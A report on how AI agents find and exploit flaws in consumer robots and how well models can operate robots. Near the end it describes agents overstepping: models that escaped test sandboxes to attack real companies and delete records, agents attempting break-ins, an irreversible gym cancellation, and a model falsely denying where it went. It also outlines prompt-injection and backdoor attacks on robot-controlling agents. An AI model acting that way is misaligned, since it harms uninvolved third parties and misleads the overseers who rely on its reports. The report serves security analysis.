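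The mower reported its position every 30 seconds over an unencrypted connection and stored detailed 3D maps of the owner's property. It also had a mobile data modem that owners had no documented way to switch off, so moving the mower to a separate Wi-Fi network would not have cut it off from the internet. The researchers found that an outside client had stayed connected to Hookii's server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes, but they did not establish whether this was an intruder.

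The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections without checking who was connecting. The researchers read the phone app's code and counted 177 commands that the exoskeleton would accept, some of which control the motors. They also found a working login for the company's support mailbox, which held an estimated 3,300 emails. The most worrying possible flaw was an arithmetic error in the code that might reverse a motor setting while someone was wearing the exoskeleton, but they did not confirm it with a working test.

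The window cleaner also let any nearby device connect. CAI worked out the robot's command format from the phone app and tested 16 commands on the robot. The researchers point out that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot was attached to a window. The Bluetooth module's data sheet lists a range of up to 70 metres, so the attacker could do this from the street.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to report the flaws to all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports from outsiders. The study mentions no repairs from any of them. The researchers chose not to apply for CVE entries because they think the system does little to get products fixed. A count of robot flaws based on CVE entries would therefore miss all 38.

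### How much the agent did by itself

The study's abstract and conclusion describe CAI as finding the flaws autonomously, but the method section describes a human operator "in the loop". The operators gave CAI only the name of each product, and the agent found the network and wireless connections by itself. People then guided the testing and intervened for safety reasons when it reached the makers' cloud servers. The researchers write that they identified the exoskeleton's flaws "supported by CAI".

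The word "autonomously" therefore fits the first survey but not the whole assessment. The researchers don't record how often people intervened or what they suggested, so readers can't tell which findings the agent would have made alone.

The study doesn't name the operators either, but its authors are specialists. One of them, Olivier Laflamme, later published the G1 EDU flaws. The experiment shows what an agent can do with experts nearby. The researchers did not test beginners, which would be necessary to support the claim that anyone could do the same.

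Their timings have similar problems. The three assessments took about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The researchers say these durations are approximate, not controlled measurements. For the exoskeleton, the comparison did include a separate human-led assessment, in which an outside team got similar results in about 5 hours.

These figures don't support the abstract's statement that such work would previously have taken months. The researchers' own estimate of 33 hours is less than one working week, though they add that several specialists would share the work, which brings the total to person-weeks. On their numbers, the agent was nearly five times as fast as experts. That would save a security company a lot of time, but it doesn't show how much an agent helps someone who couldn't have done the work at all.

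The count of 38 flaws is also generous. The researchers found two of the exoskeleton's flaws only by reading code and have no working test for them. On the window cleaner, they saw one data leak once but could not reproduce it, and they inferred another flaw from a chip's usual settings. Two more entries are failures to comply with privacy law. Without these six, 32 remain, including two lawnmower entries that largely describe the same unencrypted connection. The researchers disclose all of this in their inventory but still include every entry in the headline number.

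Alias Robotics makes CAI and also develops a defensive product, the Robot Immune System. A European grant for that product partly funded the study, which ends by calling for defences run by AI agents. The company benefits if readers believe that CAI is powerful and that older defences are inadequate, which is a reason to be careful with the study's broad claims about speed and expertise. This conflict of interest matters less for specific findings, such as a login shared by every mower, because the mower's manufacturer or another tester can check them.

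### An agent running on a humanoid

An AI agent can also attack other systems from inside a robot. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), an earlier paper with the same main title, describes installing CAI on the computer of a Unitree G1 humanoid and directing it at Unitree's servers.

The agent worked in four phases. It listed the robot's live connections and the servers at the other end, looked for weaknesses, prepared attacks, and drew up a table of possible ways in. It also confirmed the Bluetooth flaw behind UniPwn, which Makris and Finisterre had already found.

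CAI then tried once to log in anonymously to the message servers that collect the robot's status reports, but the servers rejected the login. It next prepared sessions using digital certificates. The researchers held these back for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

A robot is a useful base for an attacker because the maker's servers are already set up to accept its connections. An intruder who controls the robot may be able to use its stored credentials, and the traffic comes from a legitimate customer's machine. The researchers say the agent's survey triggered no defences, but they could observe only the robot's side of the connection, so Unitree may have logged the activity without reacting.

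The paper is short and leaves out which language model CAI used, how long the run took and how much people helped. It is good evidence that such an agent can run on a humanoid's computer and produce a plausible plan, but weak evidence that the agent could have broken into Unitree's cloud.

### The DJI Romo

In early 2026 an AI agent helped Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally reach thousands of robots. Azdoufal, who later investigated Eiliko, had bought a DJI Romo vacuum and wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller. DJI offered no way to do this, so Azdoufal set out to write an app.

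The app had to communicate with DJI's servers the way the official app does. To work out how, Azdoufal had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyse the traffic between the vacuum and the servers, according to PC Gamer. Azdoufal also extracted the vacuum's security token, which proves to the servers that a user owns a particular machine.

When the app connected, DJI's servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The token gave access to information including live video, microphone audio, maps and status data, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. Azdoufal reported the problem to The Verge.

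*A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, attributes the access to a misconfiguration of DJI's servers. The AI agent didn't break through any protection. Azdoufal told The Verge, as quoted by the blog oldnfo, "I didn't bypass, I didn't crack, brute force, whatever". By 17 February DJI had closed the main hole but other problems remained, according to Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026).

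Azdoufal might never have found the misconfiguration without an app that communicated with DJI's servers, and writing one by hand would have required him to figure out an undocumented system. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites the case as a sign that coding tools help people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. Azdoufal is a software engineer, so he is a poor example of this, but the coding agent did save him a good deal of tedious work.

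Safety training was unlikely to prevent this, because an owner's request to drive a vacuum with a game controller looks harmless.

### What the strongest models can do

CAI's robot tests and the Romo case involved models older than the best ones available in December 2026. The clearest evidence of what current models can do comes from a test on an office network without robots. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes how OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company called Zero Energy.

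The institute deliberately left a way into its earlier test networks, but this time it left none and followed common security practice. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The table combines figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

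| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The models worked autonomously in these runs, with no human help, which was not the case in the robot study. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, decided what to do next, and built their own tools when they needed them. The institute had not seen this kind of original research on its test networks before.

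The test conditions favoured the attacker. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. It was also smaller than most company networks. A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. Thesis9 reports that the models in effect started with a foothold inside the network.

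That last condition is fairly realistic for robots. An attacker who has infected one laptop in a laboratory also starts from a foothold, and many robots on local networks have far weaker protection than Zero Energy had. But robots use Bluetooth and unusual hardware, which the test didn't include. The closest thing to a test on machinery came earlier, in April 2026, when the AI Security Institute tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated industrial site. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-type systems and failed to complete the test, so the result provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

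Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports newer results from FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, at least twice GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which makes a great difference. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work in testing, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security professionals, responded to 95%. A member of the public who asks the released GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a network would therefore be unlikely to get the same results as the institute.

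Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to restrict because no company controls access to them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AI Security Institute analysis that put them four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap held, people could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards sometime in 2027. The institute cautions that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps.

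### Was expertise ever the barrier?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that AI has automated work that used to require deep knowledge of ROS, but the flaws they list are evidence against this. None of the 38 is in ROS, and they describe only one of the three robots, the lawnmower, as running it. The lawnmower's worst flaws were an open debugging service, a shared login, a default password and an exposed database, all of which an experienced tester of office networks would recognise at once. On this evidence, flaws in robots like these went unfound because few people had looked, not because robotics is difficult.

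The agent still matters, because a flaw that is easy to exploit can still take work to find. To send the window-cleaning robot a command, someone first had to unpack its phone app and work out how the app builds messages. This is routine for a specialist, but most owners couldn't do it. An agent can do it in the background for one product after another, including cheap ones that no specialist would spend a week on.

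The NCSC has seen the same pattern in attacks on ordinary organisations. In November 2026 it reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agent software originally designed for security testing, which was faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without it. CAI is software of this general kind, though it isn't among the six programs the agency named.

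They also sent many failed requests, which makes them easy to detect. This helps a company that monitors its network more than it helps the owner of a robot lawnmower, who probably has no way of noticing those requests.

Basic mistakes also led to most of the cases in which AI models reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026 (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). So most of the real-world evidence suggests that attackers needed little skill, and that AI mainly let them search more places, and faster.

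AI agents may also be able to find and exploit flaws in well-protected robots. The main reason to think so is Zero Energy, which two models took over even though its designers had avoided the basic mistakes. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1 EDU required combining several flaws, and the whole project took about three months. A model that can do original research on a hardened network might find a similar chain of flaws much sooner. This expectation is reasonable but has not been tested directly, since neither the institute's test nor the Alias Robotics study included an attempt on a well-protected robot.

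Attackers need the least expertise when a flaw has already been published. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced working attacks from public CVE entries at an average cost of $2.77 each. Many published robot flaws have no confirmed fix, and to exploit one, an attacker may need only an agent that can read the entry and write a program from it.

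## What an AI model can make a robot do once it is connected

Someone who breaks into a robot still has to operate it, and researchers usually test these two skills separately. In most tests of how well AI models operate robots, people connected the model to the robot, so the results don't measure whether the model could have broken in.

The results vary greatly with the kind of command the model has to give. A model that can't get a humanoid off the floor by controlling its joints may easily make the same robot walk forward by sending it a command to do so.

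### Levels of control

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five providers and connected them to robots in four ways.

| Level | What the model produces | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The next small movement, such as a force for each motor | Carries out that one step |
| Written program | A Python program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | Runs the program many times a second |
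| Training a controller | A simulated training course, with a rule for scoring good movement | Practises until it has learned a controller |
| Pretrained controller | A speed and direction, or a decision about a movement the controller proposes | Moves the joints and, on a legged robot, keeps it upright |

Legged robots are much harder for an AI model to control directly than robot arms. The model has to set every joint of a legged robot, and a small mistake can tip the robot over. With an arm, the model only has to choose where the gripper should go next, and other software works out the joint angles. The arm is also bolted down, so the model can often correct a mistake.

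A model can write a program for a robot in advance, and the program then runs without the model. TechTalks' *How Nvidia’s ASPIRE framework accelerates robot programming with self-improving AI* (2026) describes an agent that writes Python code for a robot. When the robot fails, the agent reads the record of the run, looks for the cause and rewrites the code. It also saves what it learned for later tasks.

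Pretrained walking controllers are available for most commercial four-legged robots, so an intruder who takes over such a robot doesn't have to build a controller. Berman and colleagues warn that testing an AI model without one understates what the model could do with a real robot.

### Project Fetch

In August 2025 Anthropic asked eight employees with little experience with robots to get a Unitree Go2 to fetch a beach ball (*Project Fetch*, 2025). It split them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and LiDAR, write a program for steering it, and finally write one that would fetch the ball without a person steering.

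The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to connect to a Go2, and some of the instructions online are wrong. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method because of bad information, had no connection by lunch, and eventually got a hint from the organisers. Once that team had connected to the camera, it wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude did, but the program was harder to use because it showed only occasional still pictures.

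One person on the team with Claude also built a language interface as a side project, so that the robot would walk or do push-ups in response to ordinary sentences.

The same team nearly walked the robot into the other team's table by ordering it to move at one metre per second for five seconds when the table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Claude had written most of the program, but Anthropic blames the mistake on the team's arithmetic.

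With only two teams, the trial can't separate Claude's effect from differences between the people. Anthropic also points out that its employees use Claude every day, so the team without it may have been unusually disoriented.

Before the trial, Anthropic checked whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. The model got stuck on connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, a follow-up published in June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 three times on most of the same tasks, leaving out those that needed a handheld controller.

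| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams had completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four and one more | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The model did not act entirely alone. A researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Code into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The researcher gave no technical help, but the model never had to get past a password or a Bluetooth check, and a person could have stopped any command.

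The comparison is also with two teams of beginners, who had a single day with an unfamiliar robot. A roboticist who knew the Go2 would have been much faster than either team. The time saved still matters for security, because an intruder who gets into an unfamiliar robot also has to work out how to read its camera and send it movement commands. That took the beginners hours, and by June 2026 a model could do it in minutes.

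Opus 4.7 failed to return the ball, the task the project is named after. Its program got the robot behind the ball and in position to knock it back, but then couldn't control the ball well enough. People using the handheld controller had managed to return it with some practice, by watching where it rolled and adjusting the next push.

An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that made the robot fetch the ball without a person steering. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could do the same with more time and better supporting software, but their experiment didn't show this.

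### Results without a walking controller

All of Project Fetch relied on the Go2's built-in ability to walk. Berman and colleagues removed that ability in some of their tests, most of which ran in simulation. They asked models to make a collapsed robot stand up and to keep a standing robot balanced.

No model got the Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up by any method. The Go2 was easier, and Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show it was stable. But Opus 4.6 never got the Go2 to stand up when the starting positions included lying on its back.

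In the manipulation tests, the models controlled a simulated robot arm in a kitchen to do tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. They received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and replied with the gripper's next movement. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 trials. Newer models often reached the right object and sometimes grasped it, but failed at a later stage.

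Much of the difficulty was in judging positions. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor it could place on the camera image to learn what object was there and how far away it was, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. For walking robots, a compass reading helped every model, while most changes to the image made little difference.

### Results with a pretrained controller

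For the arm, Berman and colleagues used MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. MolmoAct generated each proposed movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

Every language model did far better supervising MolmoAct than controlling the arm itself. But they all did worse than MolmoAct alone, because they overruled good proposals. Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, overruled MolmoAct too often and scored below two older Claude models.

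The language models were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Some models succeeded at least occasionally, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share. So a language model with access to a robot may be able to extend what the robot's own software can do, though this test showed it on only three tasks.

In the walking tests, the model sent the simulated Go2 a speed and direction and received pictures from its camera. The eleven tasks included finding an object, getting through a maze and returning home from memory. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 overall, and Opus 4.6 about 40. Models usually reached something they could see, but did badly when they had to remember where the robot was.

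The researchers also tested the models on a real Go2, but in too few runs for reliable percentages. The robot started about 25 feet (7.6 metres) from a table marked with a blue X, facing away from it. The models generally turned the robot until the table was in view and then walked it forward, but many stopped it too early and some of the older ones walked it past the table. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. In another test, Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to one side, but the robot walked into the bin, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

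No model completed a loop of the office corridors. In mid-2026, then, a model could drive a robot dog to a visible target in the same room but would probably get lost on the way to the other end of the building.

### How far a robot walks between decisions

Controlling a legged robot's joints takes about 83 decisions a second. The models that Berman and colleagues tested made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers paused the simulated legged robots while the model worked out each step of direct control, so slowness does not explain the failures to stand the humanoid up.

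A real robot keeps moving between the model's decisions. At 0.4 decisions a second, the model decides every 2.5 seconds, and at 0.2, every 5 seconds. A robot walking at 1 metre per second therefore covers 2.5 to 5 metres between decisions. The delays get longer when the model processes images or reasons, according to rough timings from the researchers' logs.

| What the model is doing | Time per decision | Distance covered at 1 m/s |
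|---|---|---|
| Deciding fast enough to control the joints | 0.012 seconds | 1.2 cm |
| Deciding 0.2 to 0.4 times a second | 2.5 to 5 seconds | 2.5 to 5 m |
| Looking at one or two pictures, without reasoning | 5 to 15 seconds | 5 to 15 m |
| Reasoning at length (Opus 4.6 and 4.7) | 15 to 60 seconds | 15 to 60 m |

A newer model had the same problem. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on robot experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes an attempt to have Astra take over a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted five seconds because Astra couldn't produce commands quickly enough.

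A built-in walking controller removes most of this obstacle because it runs on the robot and doesn't wait for the language model. The software in a humanoid corrects its balance hundreds of times a second, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?*

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the humanoid maker Figure trained such a controller. Thousands of simulated robots, each with slightly different physical properties, practised walking by trial and error on different kinds of ground. They also tripped, slipped and got shoved. Figure then used the controller on its real robots without further tuning. A robot trained this way can recover from a push while the language model is still processing the previous picture.

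Drones divide the work in a similar way. *Robot builds a robot’s brain* (2025) describes how the flight controller keeps a drone level without input from the pilot, and compares this to breathing during sleep.

The walking controller keeps the robot upright but doesn't choose a sensible route. If someone steps in front of a robot that is following an order from five seconds earlier, the language model can't react in time, and the robot may walk into them unless it has working obstacle avoidance.

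A model can reduce this risk by ordering short movements and stopping the robot after each one. Suppose it moves the robot half a metre at a time and takes ten seconds to process each new picture. Walking 7.6 metres, the distance to the table in the Go2 test, would take 16 moves and nearly three minutes, compared with about eight seconds without stopping. That is too slow to chase a rolling ball, but fast enough to move the robot into the next room and take photographs.

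### Programs that react without the model

A model can also avoid the delay by writing a program that reacts for it. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models wrote software to make a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, divided the job into making a 3D model of the office, locating the drone, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph, and following them. Models had to match the results that Andon Labs' staff had already achieved on each part with help from coding agents.

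Claude Fable 5 was the best of the 15 models tested. Over ten simulated runs, it matched the standard at least once on four of the five parts, and its average matched the standard on three. On a real drone, its software followed a person more closely than the standard software did.

But Fable 5 couldn't get the drone from room to room. Its 3D model of the office was inaccurate, and it flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The drone also moved slowly, and Andon Labs used only one office with few people in it, so the test provides little evidence about following someone through a crowd.

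Following a walking person requires constant small corrections, which a language model looking at one picture every ten seconds couldn't make. The program could make them without waiting for the model, which had finished writing it before the flight. The delay between a model's decisions therefore matters much less for tasks that the model can turn into a program than for tasks that nobody can plan for.

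### Newer models and robot arms

The models in *Claude plays robotics* predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions that other software carried out. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra can specify a robot gripper's exact positions itself. Astra was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specifically for robots.

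Robocurve, a start-up listed by the investor Y Combinator, scores frontier models on real robots and published a demonstration of Astra picking up and placing blocks. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra, using a robot arm, put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Fitting the puzzle piece takes more precision because it has to line up with the slot and needs the right amount of pressure, while the block can land anywhere in the bowl.

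These tasks differ from those in the simulated kitchen, so comparing the two results doesn't measure how much models improved. Nineteen successes in 20 is still far higher than 5.5%, even for an easy task.

More abstract commands don't always help a model control a robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests of Astra on a two-armed robot. When Astra used camera images to guide the movements itself, it succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose from a menu of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of trials on the easier test. It also had less information in that version, so the menu may not be the only reason for the low score.

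Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) summarises a study in which Astra shared control of a gripper with π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and the two completed 48% of a selection of RoboDojo tasks.

By late November 2026, language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems by the evaluation company Playground, with GPT-6.2 Astra first. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that the leading system's odds of beating a 2024 reference model had doubled about every five weeks since September, compared with every five months before that.

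The top language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on real robots. Counting failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115, so a single attempt must have taken about three minutes and cost about $12.

Playground calculates that the model would complete about nine in ten within a year if progress continued at its pace since September, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the previous two years. The higher estimate is based on only three months of results.

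The cause of the models' rapid improvement is also unclear. Ilie and colleagues wrote in June that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and attributed the models' progress to general scaling. Playground found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were much better at controlling robots than their coding ability would predict. It believes that AI companies have begun training models specifically for robots, but concedes that it can't identify the cause from its public results.

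### The humanoid in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test of language models on a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Across all the tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

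The walking result is consistent with the July finding that no model could stand the G1 up. Artificial Analysis tested steering by scoring whether the robot reached its goal, whereas the July task was to get the robot up from the floor by moving each joint.

Success rates also don't show whether the model understands what it is doing. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five recent Claude models in control of a simulated robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, although the models nearly always behaved safely when the researchers described the same situations in text. The researchers attribute much of the problem to models misunderstanding their surroundings. They designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be different.

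Robocurve's RoboHarm test recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 hazardous trials on real robot arms, according to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026). Refusals were also rare in Sun, Leet and colleagues' experiments.

### Agents that owners connect to robots

An AI agent doesn't have to break into a robot if the owner has already connected the two. OpenClaw, an open-source program originally meant for desktop computers, lets a language model carry out tasks for its user. Humanoid.guide's *OpenClaw Connects AI Agents to Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot* describes an add-on, or "skill", that connects OpenClaw to the G1.

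The owner sends a message such as "forward 1m" through a chat app, and the agent interprets it and sends the command to the robot. The agent can also fetch pictures from the robot's camera and post them in the chat. With an optional navigation program, the owner can give a destination, and the program plans the route and avoids obstacles.

Another connector, RosClaw, links OpenClaw to robots that use ROS 2, so the agent can use standard ROS programs to navigate and plan arm movements. ROSA, one of several similar tools in Context Awesome's list of developer software, *awesome ai robotics*, lets people inspect, diagnose and operate ROS robots in ordinary language.

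These connections give an agent very different amounts of authority.

| Connection | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw skill for the G1 | Make the robot walk and turn, and get pictures from its camera |
| RosClaw | Set destinations and arm movements for ROS 2 robots |
| OpenClaw with a NERO robot arm | Write and run Python programs that move the arm |
| Claude Code on a laptop plugged into a Go2, as in Project Fetch | Write and run its own programs for the robot, if a person approves the commands |

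An agent that can only request a short walk can do little that is unexpected. One that writes its own programs can use any function the robot makes available to programmers, possibly including some the owner doesn't know about. How much an agent can do through a ROS connector depends on which messages the connector passes on. If it passed on all of them, the agent could have as much control as the robot's own software.

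The owner's chat account can also control the robot, so anyone who took over that account could probably send the robot orders from another country without finding a flaw in it. This is an inference from how the connection works. Humanoid.guide reports no such case, but it warns about giving an agent authority over both a robot's motors and logins tied to a person's identity.

An owner who is away may have to rely on the agent's account of what the robot did. In simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 falsely denied, in 62 of 100 runs, that it had entered a private office, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. An agent's written report is therefore weak evidence of where the robot has been, and camera pictures or the robot's own logs are better.

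Some connectors link an agent to more than one robot. Humanoid.guide describes a toolkit from Peaq that lets agents share skills and coordinate several robots, and mentions hospital delivery robots as a possible use. An agent coordinating a group of robots would have authority over all of them.

### The case for robot-use agents

Isola expects connections like these to become common. AI agents already operate computers by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A "robot-use agent" would similarly operate a robot through its cameras and motors.

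Researchers doubted that language models could fully control robots, mainly because the models were too slow and were poor at reasoning about space and about physical cause and effect. Isola thinks newer models such as Fable and Astra have begun to overcome these limits, though the debate continues.

The main claim in *Robot-Use Agents* is that general language models could spread robot intelligence quickly. Companies that build dedicated robot software are still trying out competing designs, and they have nothing like the data centres that already serve language models. Isola accepts that a general model would perform much worse than software built for a particular robot. Its effect would come from the number of machines it could use, including many whose makers never planned for it.

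Project Fetch supports part of this argument. Opus 4.7 learned to use a robot dog in minutes, although Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to train it for robotics. *Claude plays robotics* gives less support to Isola's suggestion that a model might control a car as easily as a factory arm. Berman and colleagues found that performance depended as much on the robot's body and controls as on the model. Robots with a good built-in controller are the most likely to become useful to a general model soon.

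Roboticists disagree about whether general models will replace dedicated ones. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model might be able to handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot. A robot that depended on it would still need a smaller model on board in case the internet connection failed.

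## How an AI agent could come to misuse a robot, and the harm that could follow

An AI agent with access to a robot could misuse it because a person told it to, or because someone hid instructions in material it reads. It could also overstep while doing a legitimate job, or pursue aims of its own. People already direct agents to attack computer networks, and agents have overstepped on ordinary jobs, but evidence of agents pursuing their own aims comes mostly from staged tests.

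### A person directs the agent

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which people used Claude agents to carry out cyberattacks. The attackers, believed to have links to China, first tricked Claude with extended role-playing, according to Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. They targeted organisations' computer systems, not robots, but a robot's control plane consists largely of ordinary computer services, so a similar agent could attack it.

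An AI agent could misuse a robot even if the person giving it orders intends no harm. Sammy Azdoufal only wanted to steer a robot vacuum with a game controller, but with Claude Code's help he ended up with access to about 7,000 vacuums.

### Hidden instructions deceive a trusted agent

An attacker can misuse an agent that already has permission to operate a robot by putting instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. If the agent follows them, the robot receives a valid command from an authorised source, so a login check on the robot would not stop the command.

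Sun and Zhang's planted instructions usually worked on an agent controlling a simulated robot arm, and CHAI's misleading signs worked on a small real vehicle. These experiments show the deception can work, but they don't measure how often criminals attempt it.

An attacker might also tamper with the model in advance. In *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, DeGeurin (2026) describes how computer scientists planted a backdoor in an AI model so that a secret code word triggered a harmful action. Unlike a prompt injection, the code word contains no instruction, and the model has already learned what to do when it appears, so a filter for suspicious orders would have little to detect.

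The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, by Huang and colleagues, cites earlier backdoor experiments in which harmless-looking commands or cues in the surroundings triggered malicious actions. The attacker has to alter the model before the robot uses it. Someone with root access might do this by replacing a model stored on the robot. Laflamme lists such a replacement among the possible consequences of the G1 flaws.

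### The agent oversteps

An agent oversteps when it pursues its task in ways that its user didn't ask for and wouldn't have approved. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes a small example from Australia. The user was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place to test whether the booking system would allow it. The cancellation went through, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

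The agent was running on OpenClaw, a program that an add-on connects to the Unitree G1. An agent that finds out what is possible by trying it is more dangerous when it controls a robot, because a collision, unlike a customer's removal from a gym's list, cannot be undone.

OpenAI's agents have also overstepped during routine work. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agents tried to break into government and university websites while collecting data. They turned to hacking when they had trouble getting the data by ordinary means. Transluce, the research lab that identified three of the incidents, found only a small number of attempts in each and no evidence that any had worked.

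### Anthropic's four incidents

The most detailed evidence of overstepping comes from Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It discovered a fourth incident in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

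All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were part of the exercise.

| Model | What it did to real systems | What happened next |
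|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It was preparing another package when the session ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but continued |
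| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It stopped when it realised that the system was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

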